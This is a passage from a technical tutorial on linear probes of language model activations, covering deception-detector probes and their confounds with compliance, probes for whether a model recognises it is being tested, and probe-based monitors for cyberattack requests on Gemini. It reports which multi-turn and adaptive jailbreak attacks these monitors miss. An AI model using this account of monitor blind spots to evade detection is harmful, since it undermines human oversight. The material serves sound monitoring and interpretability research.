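| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same kind of statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
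| Instructions to be honest or "untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or "dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat: true and false answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
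| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the nine earlier probes look useful in the "own prompts" column, where they score between 0.86 and 0.94, but two of those six fall below 0.5 when both answers follow the same prompt. The "Are you a helpful AI?" probe, which uses the method that had detected sleeper agents almost perfectly, does little better than guessing even in the easier test.

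On the compliance test, eight of the nine probes score far below 0.5. The exception, "Are you being deceptive?", scores 0.956, but this is not a success because its scores are reversed on other tests. These tests show which cue a probe follows when truth and compliance conflict, but they are deliberately extreme and don't measure how often the probes would fail in ordinary use.

Agreement with the system prompt is confounded with truth throughout the DolusChat training data, because the truthful answer repeats information from the prompt and the false answer contradicts it. Probes trained on this data scored 0.989 on compliance for Gemma 3 27B but 0.032 for Llama, so which cue a probe learns seems to depend on the model as well as the data.

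The low scores under the persona prompt could have had a simpler cause. The model hadn't written the true answers under that prompt, and such out-of-place text may confuse a probe. To check, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and false answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false ones were out of place instead. Seven of the nine probes did better than under the persona prompt, and the score of the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Out-of-place text alone therefore can't explain the failures.

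They then built a new probe by adding examples in which honesty conflicts with obedience. For example, the system prompt might demand the answer "No" to every question, and the user might ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The answer "Yes" is labelled "honest" even though it breaks the instruction and is very unlikely. Adding such examples to the chat version of the true and false statements, without adding any new topics, raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the "own prompts" score from 0.899 to 0.981.

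The perfect scores on the confound tests are unsurprising, since the new training data targeted compliance and likelihood. The improvement on the personas is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. Some confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 when both persona answers followed the same prompt. The new probe also scored lower on fictional worlds, with 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. The study covered only single exchanges, but models may drift into a persona over a long conversation.

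### The wording around the contrast examples

A difference-of-means probe needs two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest. In a probe for whether a model recognises a test, one set announces an evaluation and the other describes ordinary use. There are many ways to word these prompts, and two published studies that used different wordings got conflicting results on whether larger models score higher or lower.

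Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs with the same task text. Each pair gave one direction per model, and Noël scored every direction on the same 400 prompts. On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the score rose with model size for 21 pairs and fell for 15. The correlation with the logarithm of size ranged from −0.988 to 0.939, which includes both published values. For one description of an evaluation, changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation from 0.94 to −0.82.

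A correlation across four models can easily be large by chance. But when Noël recalculated the trends on separate halves of the scoring prompts, the results were similar, with a reliability of 0.874 after correcting for the smaller samples. So each wording has a repeatable trend on these models, though we can infer little from it about model size in general. Both positive and negative correlations also appeared in the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families.

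The directions depended heavily on the wording. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings, but from separate halves of the tasks, were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of about 0.37, or an angle of 68 degrees. Using more tasks with one pair of wordings therefore gives a very precise estimate of a direction that another pair would not reproduce.

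Noël measured how consistently a study of this kind would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of wordings, the value was 0.018. An unlimited number of scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541. If the models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would reach the conventional target of 0.80. These estimates rest on only four models and depend on how varied the 36 pairs were. Unstated details, such as which tokens to drop before averaging, accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores across 12 versions of the procedure.

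The scoring prompts had a confound as well. The "testing" prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" prompts were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for one class and "write" and "message" for the other. Any direction that responds to multiple-choice format would separate the two classes, which probably explains why the scrambled directions described in the previous section came close to the published scores.

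The comparison with word counts shows that a high score on these prompts is weak evidence that a model recognises a test. It doesn't prove that the probes were worse than a text classifier, because the classifier was trained on the labels of these prompts, while the probes' directions came from separate data.

### From short prompts to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues encountered a different kind of shift with their cyberattack probes. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, but Gemini users can send up to about a million tokens. To make long test prompts, they combined harmful and harmless requests with the code of several software projects. They placed the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last project.

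They also tested conversations that become harmful over several turns, and "adaptive" attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as natural parts of a story. The table shows the share of attacks each method missed and its false alarms on long harmless prompts. The section on training classifiers explains the pooling rules.

| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
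|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Rolling-means attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

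The mean and ordinary attention probes missed most long attacks, as the earlier pooling example suggested. The probe that takes the highest running average missed few of them, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so its low miss rates come partly from flagging too much. Rolling-means attention was the best compromise among the probes in this table trained only on short prompts.

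Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as changing the pooling rule, but cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs to improve a score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at variants of MultiMax. Its final design and the rolling-means probe had similar overall error, and the differences were not statistically significant.

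Other shifts remained difficult. The training data included multi-turn attacks, but the rolling-means probe still missed 26.3% of new ones. It missed 42.5% of the adaptive attacks, which were absent from its training data, but only 2.4% of existing jailbreaks, which are ready-made tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The prompted Gemini classifier missed fewer multi-turn and adaptive attacks than the probe but still missed many, so these inputs are hard even for a method that reads the full text. All the probes also used cut-offs chosen with a heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary requests, which raises the number of missed attacks.

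Kramár and colleagues then combined the two methods in a cascade. The probe scores every request. A request below a low cut-off counts as harmless and one above a high cut-off counts as an attack. The language model classifies only the requests in between:

- score ≤ τ₁: harmless
- τ₁ < score < τ₂: ask the language model
- score ≥ τ₂: attack

Using the probe for most requests and sending the other 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. One such cascade beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The probe adds almost no cost because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

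A cascade helps only when the probe's errors fall between the two cut-offs. If an unfamiliar attack gets a very low score, it never reaches the language model. The mean probe would probably cause this problem on long prompts. Also sending the language model a random sample of low-scoring requests would help discover such failures, but wouldn't prevent them.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to remove a confound is to match the examples. In the opening example, the researcher would pair each harmful command with a harmless command and each harmful question with a harmless question, so that grammatical mood gives no information about the label. But matching removes only the differences that the researcher thought of. DolusChat pairs true and false answers to the same prompt, yet its probe failed the compliance test on Llama. Rewriting examples to match them can also add a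 difference, for instance if a language model writes all the harmless partners in its own style.

Whole collections are harder still to match. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports this difficulty in detecting whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probe has to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that the model hasn't seen. Earlier studies often took the reference texts from a later date, so the two sets differed in topic, and classifiers with no access to the model could tell them apart. An earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on one such dataset, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models deliberately trained on some questions from a benchmark and not others. Those models had seen the questions only once or twice, so weak memorisation may explain part of the difference.

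According to Braun, only a random split made before training gives an exact match, and outsiders can rarely arrange one. Commissioning new questions is more practical. GSM1k, for instance, matches the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K in human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. Researchers can use a text-only classifier to check whether such matching worked.

Another remedy is to keep entire topics and templates out of training and test the probe on them. A template is a fixed sentence pattern used to generate many examples, and a probe can easily learn the pattern. Testing on an unseen template would have exposed a probe that relied on one opening phrase. However, if harmful texts are mostly commands in every topic, testing on a held-out topic won't show whether the probe detects harm or commands. The held-out group needs to be one where the suspected correlation fails, as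 AdvBench was by accident. The group also stops being a fair test once a researcher has used its results to choose between probes.

A text-only baseline, like the raw-input baselines in the previous section, takes little compute and should be run before making any claim about activations. It can be a simple classifier on word counts, length or punctuation. If it is as accurate as the probe, the data aren't evidence that the probe found anything deeper. A low score is less informative, because a better text classifier might have found the confound. The baseline is more revealing when the label is supposed to describe the model's state, such as whether it recognises a test, than when the label describes the text. Whether a request is harmful, for example, depends on its text, so a good enough text classifier will always do well.

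Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can create false findings. Braun used a broad text-only baseline that included averaged token embeddings, short character sequences, simple statistics such as the share of digits, and word likelihoods from an independent model. In simulations with no contamination, a test based on the largest difference at any layer gave false positives 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 98.8% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit with the same amount of data, so its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0% and the probe's advantage looked larger.

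Braun instead tested how accuracy changed across layers. If A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, N is the text-only accuracy and the weights w_ℓ sum to zero, then

Σ_ℓ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − N) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ A_ℓ

so the size of the baseline no longer matters. But surface differences may also become easier or harder to read in later layers. To correct for this, Braun divided reference questions into two groups that differed in surface features about as much as the suspect and reference sets did. The model had seen neither group, so a probe that separated them could only be using surface differences. With P_ℓ as the accuracy of this placebo probe, the corrected score is

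T = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − P_ℓ)

In one simulation where surface differences became easier to read with depth, the correction reduced false positives from 71.7% to 5.0%. It worked less well in four tests on real models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, because the placebo accuracies varied too much between random splits. Their effect on T had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the test's own random variation. When Braun included this uncertainty, the p-value of the one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method then found no contamination even in models known to have it, so it seems better at preventing false claims than at finding real signals. It also controls only for the text features the researcher chose to include.

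Varied training data can weaken a confound without removing every example of it. Suppose the researcher in the opening example adds texts from a source where the link between mood and harm is reversed. If they make up a fifth of the training set, mood is right for

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

of the texts. The noisy harm direction is still right for 80%, so the best probe now follows it when the two cues disagree. The change happens as soon as the reversed source supplies more than one text in eight. The new lie detector improved in a similar way after its training data included answers that were honest but disobedient.

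Varied data helps only with the features that vary in it. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no features would take 1,024 kinds of text for each label, and a researcher can't deliberately vary a confound that nobody has noticed. Even a familiar category can contain new cases, such as the missed multi-turn attacks on Gemini. A probe can also degrade when someone optimises a model against it, because the model may lose the signal the probe reads but keep the behaviour that signal used to indicate.

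## Choosing the layer and the token position

A probe usually reads one layer and one token position, and the researcher has to choose both. The standard way to choose a layer is a layer sweep, in which the researcher trains a separate probe on each layer's activations, using the same examples, labels and settings, and plots accuracy against depth. In Alain and Bengio's image networks, the probes improved almost all the way to the last layer, but in language models accuracy often rises, levels off and then falls.

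### What a rise, a peak and a fall can mean

Suppose we train a probe at each layer to predict the sound of "hour" from the activation at "half", in "Not one hour but half" and similar sentences. The vector that enters the first layer at "half" identifies only that word, so a probe there can't beat guessing. Accuracy rises once attention has copied information about "hour" to this position. At "hour" itself, the vector identifies the word from the start, so a rise in accuracy may instead mean that a layer has put the sound into a form that a weighted sum can read, or removed unrelated variation that was hiding it.

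Probe accuracy in the earliest layers also matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) looked for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require. Accuracy in the earliest layers was already well above the 16.7% expected from guessing, because the wording of the questions partly revealed their level. Accuracy then rose and levelled off. Only the rise could reflect anything the layers had computed, and part of it could have occurred because the same wording became easier for the probe to use.

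A peak in probe accuracy marks the layer where this kind of probe reads the property most easily. That layer may not be the one that computes the property, or the only one that stores it. Suppose layer 8 represents a property by adding +1 for one class and −1 for the other along one direction in the residual stream, and no later layer changes this contribution. Other parts of the network add unrelated values along the same direction, which act as noise for a probe that reads it.

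| After layer | Class means | Standard deviation of the noise | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 1 and −1 | 2 | 69.1% |
| 14 | 1 and −1 | 0.8 | 89.4% |
| 30 | 1 and −1 | 1.5 | 74.8% |

This network computes the property at layer 8 and stores it from there on, but probe accuracy peaks at layer 14, where the noise happens to be smallest. The accuracy of a probe that used other coordinates to cancel the noise might peak at a different layer.

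Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe for truth that was most accurate in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, reaching 94% at layer 12. They conclude that the model's early to middle layers determine whether a statement is true. By layer 12, the model must have computed whatever the probe detects, but it could have done so several layers earlier. The probe might also be detecting something that only correlates with truth.

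A fall in probe accuracy is just as ambiguous. The layer may have erased the property, kept it in a form the probe can't read well, or enlarged the features for predicting the next word until they obscure it, and the accuracy curve alone can't distinguish these cases. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify each token from the activation at its own position. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around mid-depth, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. In a model whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, the earlier positions can at most help to guess the current token, so later layers must have got most of the recovered information from the mid-depth vector at the same position, where the probes couldn't read it well.

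### Middle layers and the last layer

Researchers have often used the last layer by default. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this choice on 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for vectors that represent whole texts. Their models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective, such as predicting the next token.

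When many intermediate layers are compared with a single other layer, noise alone would usually put at least one of them ahead, so a better result from some intermediate layer is weak evidence. The larger improvements are more convincing.

Rizwan and colleagues also used MTEB, mostly with newer models, and found nearly the opposite at mid-depth. Scores on classification, retrieval and text similarity rose through the early layers, dipped at about 40–60% of the depth and then recovered. They usually peaked in the last few layers, but not consistently in the last one. The last layer was therefore a poor default in both studies, but the layers that did better were different.

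Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 linear probe evaluations on vision and language models. They recorded eight vectors in every layer, including the attention output and the MLP's hidden units, and compared each with the residual stream after the last layer. For language models, they recommend the normalised input to the MLP at 60% of the depth. On average, this fixed choice recovered 86% of the improvement over the last layer's residual stream available from picking the best layer and vector for each model and dataset. For vision models, they recommend the MLP's hidden units in the last layer, which recovered 42%. Choosing the best residual stream layer for each vision model and dataset recovered only 32%.

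These percentages are rough. Odonnat and colleagues picked each "best" combination by its test accuracy, so its advantage is partly luck, and they call it an upper bound. They also chose the fixed locations after seeing which ones did well. The MLP's hidden units have another advantage because they usually outnumber the residual stream's coordinates (four to one in GPT-2 small), which gives a linear probe more inputs. For a language model, 60% seems a reasonable place to start, but the findings on mid-depth disagree, so it is worth running a sweep as well.

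### The luck in the best of 40 layers

Choosing the highest point of a sweep inflates the score. Suppose a 40-layer model contains no information about a yes-or-no label, and the test set has 500 items. Every probe has a true accuracy of 50%, but its measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. So if the probes' errors were independent and no layer contained the information being probed for, the best layer would still average about 54.8% accuracy. Someone who reported only that layer would seem to have a result more than two standard errors above chance.

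Real layers' accuracies are correlated because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their probes tend to get the same test items right. If the accuracies of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the average excess would shrink by a factor of √(1 − 0.8), from 4.8 points to 2.2. A wider search increases the excess. With 32 attention heads per layer there are 1,280 candidates, and the best would average 57.4% if they were independent. Trying ten token positions for each head would raise this to 58.7%. The problem is usually smaller when the signal is strong, because only layers near the peak have a chance of being selected.

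The solution is to choose the layer on the validation data, as with the regularisation strength, and run only the chosen probe on the test data. The test items then have no influence on the choice, so the expected score in this example returns to 50%.

When there is too little data for three sets, nested cross-validation achieves the same thing:

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside.
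2. Run the whole sweep on the other four, training on three and validating on the fourth in turn, and choose the layer with the best average.
3. Retrain the probe for that layer on all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each part set aside once, and combine the five scores.

The folds may choose different layers, so the result measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and not any single probe.

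*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used nested cross-validation to choose the strength of regularisation. It kept all activations from one question in the same fold, because activations from a single chain of reasoning resemble each other. It also reported results for all three late layers it tried. On Qwen 2.5 7B, their average AUROCs were 0.795, 0.796 and 0.794, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. The differences were larger on Llama 3.1 8B, where layers 27, 29 and 31 scored 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838.

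### When validation chooses the wrong layer

A separate validation set removes the luck, but it can still lead to a bad choice of layer if it comes from the same source as the training data. This happened in the lie-detector study described in the previous section. For each probe, von Klinski and colleagues took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. On Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, this put most probes between layers 18 and 34, but two at layers 4 and 5. One of those two was trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on yes and no answers to "Are you being deceptive?"

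For these two, von Klinski and colleagues instead chose the layer that worked best on a separate dataset of role-played deception, which gave layers 22 and 36. The table compares the AUROCs, using the same tests as before.

| Probe | Layer | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or "dishonest" | 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
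| Honest or "dishonest" | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Eight of the ten early-layer scores are within 0.1 of guessing. The later layers give much stronger signals, although several of their scores are worse than guessing. Using a better layer therefore gave the probes a consistent signal, but it didn't make them detect truth.

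The training data probably explains the choice of early layers. In the first probe's data, the same statements follow both instructions, so a single word in the instruction determines the label. Attention can copy information about that word to later tokens within a few layers. The second probe contrasts "yes" with "no", which are already different tokens at the input. If many layers separate such data perfectly, a rule that selects the earliest will choose one near the input, where the model has computed little about the content.

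Wang and colleagues' harmful-request probes had the same problem. Even first-layer probes were 94–98% accurate on familiar data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the middle-layer probe scored 99.6% and the last-layer probe 99.5%, which gives almost no basis for choosing between them. On AdvBench, the unfamiliar collection of harmful requests, the middle-layer probe caught 31.7% and the last-layer probe 41.7%.

Probes on later layers do not always work better on unfamiliar data. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on blurred or noisy ones, the best layer was earlier the more degraded the images were. The validation data used to choose a layer should therefore differ from the training data in roughly the way the probe's eventual inputs will, and the final test should use data from a third source.

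### Which token to read

The last token of a text is a common choice because its activation can contain information from all the others, but that activation also contains information about the token itself and helps predict the next one. If one text ends in "bomb" and another in "bread", a probe at the last token may learn to recognise those words.

Reading the activations at a full stop that ends every text reduces this problem. The token is always the same, so any difference in its activations between two texts must come from context or position. Chat templates also provide fixed tokens. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe at the marker that ends the assistant's turn, because it has little meaning of its own and is identical in every example. Their chat version of an older truth probe also reads this marker, and it did much better on the personas' own prompts than the original,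 which reads the last token of a plain statement. The input also changed from a plain statement to a chat, so we can't attribute the improvement to the token.

The start of the assistant's turn is useful for predicting what a model is about to do. Donnelly and colleagues compared 11 positions in their study of whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and chose each probe's layer using held-out labels from the original model. The best position overall was in the header of the assistant's turn, just before the reasoning. But results changed sharply between there and the start of the reasoning. Their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.640 on real user conversations and rose from 0.850 to 0.929 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Another probe, built from contrasting prompts, fell from 0.931 to 0.427 on BBH.

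The examples also changed with position, because Donnelly and colleagues used a position in the answer only if the model had not yet written the symbol they were trying to predict. Later positions had fewer examples, and the two classes were more unbalanced. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall from one position to the next because the examples have changed.

Averaging over tokens avoids depending on one position. Rizwan and colleagues compared averaged activations with the last token's by measuring distances between activations, without a probe. Each test had a sentence, a paraphrase, and a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. It counted as a success if the sentence and its paraphrase were the closest pair. Averaging usually did better. Its advantage was clear on sentences with one name or entity changed, and smaller when attributes or relations changed.

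Performance with the average often dipped in the middle layers, while performance with the last token stagnated or improved slowly. A sweep over layers at one token position therefore doesn't establish the best layer for another. When averaging, Odonnat and colleagues left out padding and special tokens, including the start token, whose unusually long vector could otherwise dominate the average.

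### Separating content from position

The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* predict whether copying an activation into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for earlier positions, so the probes might do well by recognising an activation's position alone, as the section on probe capacity described. The origin control measures this shortcut by assigning one random label to each position.

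The paper also used a within-position control, which shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can beat chance only by learning which positions have higher success rates. Selectivity here is the real probe's AUROC minus the control's, averaged over 25 tasks.

| Model and layer | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
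|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The probes can distinguish positions to some extent, but this adds little to their performance, since the within-position controls did barely better than chance. All 50 real probes did better than their within-position controls, although the margin was only 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causal judgement.

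This is good evidence that the probes use more than position, but weaker evidence that they distinguish successful from unsuccessful activations within one chain of reasoning. Shuffling the labels at each position also mixes them between questions, so a probe that only detected easy questions, whose activations succeed at many positions, would also beat the control. Calculating the AUROC separately within each question would test for that.

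### Moving a probe to another layer

A probe trained at layer 12 may fail at layer 13, even if both layers contain the property. If layer 13 adds a vector u to the residual stream h, the old probe's score becomes

w·(h + u) + b = (w·h + b) + w·u

If w·u is about the same for every input, all the scores shift together, so the AUROC stays the same but the cut-off is now wrong. If w·u varies between inputs, the ranking can change as well. A probe that relies on one coordinate to cancel noise in another is especially fragile, because the next layer may change how the two coordinates vary together. Retraining the probe at each layer avoids these problems. Applying each layer's probe to the other layers without retraining shows across which layers its direction remains useful.

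Layer numbers don't carry over between models either. Counting from zero, layer 20 is 25% of the way through Llama 3.3 70B but 65% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Percentages make such comparisons possible, and both Skean and colleagues and Odonnat and colleagues use them. But a percentage alone doesn't identify the exact layer unless the rounding rule is clear. For a model with L layers, Odonnat and colleagues convert a depth of p percent to

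layer = p/100 × (L − 1), rounded down and counted from zero

so 60% means layer 47 in an 80-layer model and layer 18 in a 32-layer one. Someone who counts from one or rounds differently could end up at the next layer. A description such as "layer 47 of 80, counting from zero, at 60% depth" lets others find the same layer and compare it with layers in other models.

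## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

A network can carry information that is useless for its task, and a probe will still find it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by deliberately making a property useless. Their networks classified whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in such data, so it can't help with the classification. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

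They then probed the sentence vectors for tense, using verbs that the probe hadn't seen in training. For one of the networks, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%.

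That still leaves some information about tense that the task didn't require. In an artificial version, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller activations kept less information about it.

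These networks are small and old, but Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, found something similar in Pythia 6.9B. They gave the model prompts such as "Sarah walked because", and it correctly continued with "she". A linear probe for gender scored 100% at almost every combination of layer and token position. Wu and colleagues also searched each combination for a direction along which swapping values between two prompts would change the pronoun, and this worked at far fewer of them.

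In language research, the argument that a network may not use what a probe finds goes back largely to two studies from the same year, one of them by Ravichander and colleagues. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from a trained network's activations and measured how much its predictions got worse. Their method repeats the simpler intervention of removing one direction from the activations.

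### Removing a direction

Suppose a linear probe with weights w detects a vowel sound from the activation at "half", in "Not one hour but half". To remove its direction, a hook replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

and the remaining layers run as usual. Now w·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe gives the same answer every time. The researcher then checks whether the model still prefers "an" to "a".

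If the preference disappears, something along that direction affected the output. That could be the sound, a property that correlates with it, or general damage to the activation. If nothing changes, the network may not use the sound, or it may also hold the same information along another direction. Later layers could also recover it from "hour", whose activation the hook did not change.

To remove the direction found by a probe fitted on standardised coordinates, one first divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. Jiang points out that this increases the relative weight of coordinates that hardly vary. In one model, the converted direction carried no more variance than a random one, so removing it had almost no effect and gave no evidence about what the model used. The hook must also alter activations at the same capture point used to train the probe.

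Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, tries to remove the other directions as well:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its direction out of all the activations. With more than two classes, project out one direction per class.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label.
4. Remove all the collected directions inside the running model and measure its output.

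A large drop in performance is now better evidence that the network uses the property, because linear probes can no longer find it. But each round removes more of the activation, so researchers need to compare the drop with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. If performance stays the same, the output didn't depend on the property being linearly decodable at that layer. The network could still use a nonlinear form of the property, or use it elsewhere.

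### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to the final layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. In the first experiment, the input also included the word BERT was predicting, so its accuracy was about 94% before INLP removed any directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
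|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the start and end of phrases well, yet removing this information did not lower the network's performance. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 points for removing random directions.

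The changes were also what one would expect from losing part-of-speech information. With the target word masked, removing this information reduced BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Part of speech is more useful for predicting determiners because there are only a few of them, compared with thousands of nouns. In the examples that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and", "of" and "a" turned into "rotate", "say" and "final".

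"Amnesic Probing" lists grammatical dependency among the properties that matter, but the result for it is much weaker. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing the same number of random directions harmed the model's word predictions nearly as much.

A second control points the same way. Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct label back as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for the coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency, so the dependency removal had also destroyed other information. (The retraining itself helps by a few points, which is how the first figure can exceed the original 94%.)

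They also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it. They tested only six properties, so they could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence for their conclusion, but only about BERT's last layer. BERT may have used those boundaries in earlier layers, and removing them from some middle layers did reduce accuracy when the target word was hidden.

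Later layers can also restore what an intervention removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy, as long as the word itself was visible. The removal matrix removes only linear information from one layer, and the word itself still indicates its likely part of speech.

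### Two copies of one bit

A toy network shows why removing one direction isn't enough. Let y be 1 for a vowel sound and −1 for a consonant sound, and suppose the network stores it twice:

h = (y, y)

A probe that reads the first coordinate is always right. Removing that probe's direction leaves (0, y), but a new probe can still read the second coordinate with perfect accuracy.

| What later layers read | Model after removing the first copy | New probe |
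|---|---|---|
| First copy | Fails | 100% |
| Second copy | Works normally | 100% |
| Sum of both | Works normally | 100% |

In the first row, the model fails even though the information is still there. In the other rows, the removal does no harm, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use y.

Jiang's *Refit the Probe* tested whether this happens in trained networks, using three tasks. The first was the bracket depth task described earlier. In the second, the network read zeros and ones and reported at each step whether the number of ones so far was odd (the parity). In the third, it had to give the combined result of a sequence of permutations of three objects. Jiang trained transformers, two older recurrent networks and two versions of Mamba, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention. Each network had four layers of width 128, and Jiang trained each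 architecture four times on each task.

In 58 of the 60 resulting networks, a probe retrained after removing one direction came within 2 percentage points of its original accuracy. On bracket depth, removing the direction from the transformer's first layer reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but the retrained probe still scored 100%. On parity, the probe's accuracy for Mamba was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after retraining.

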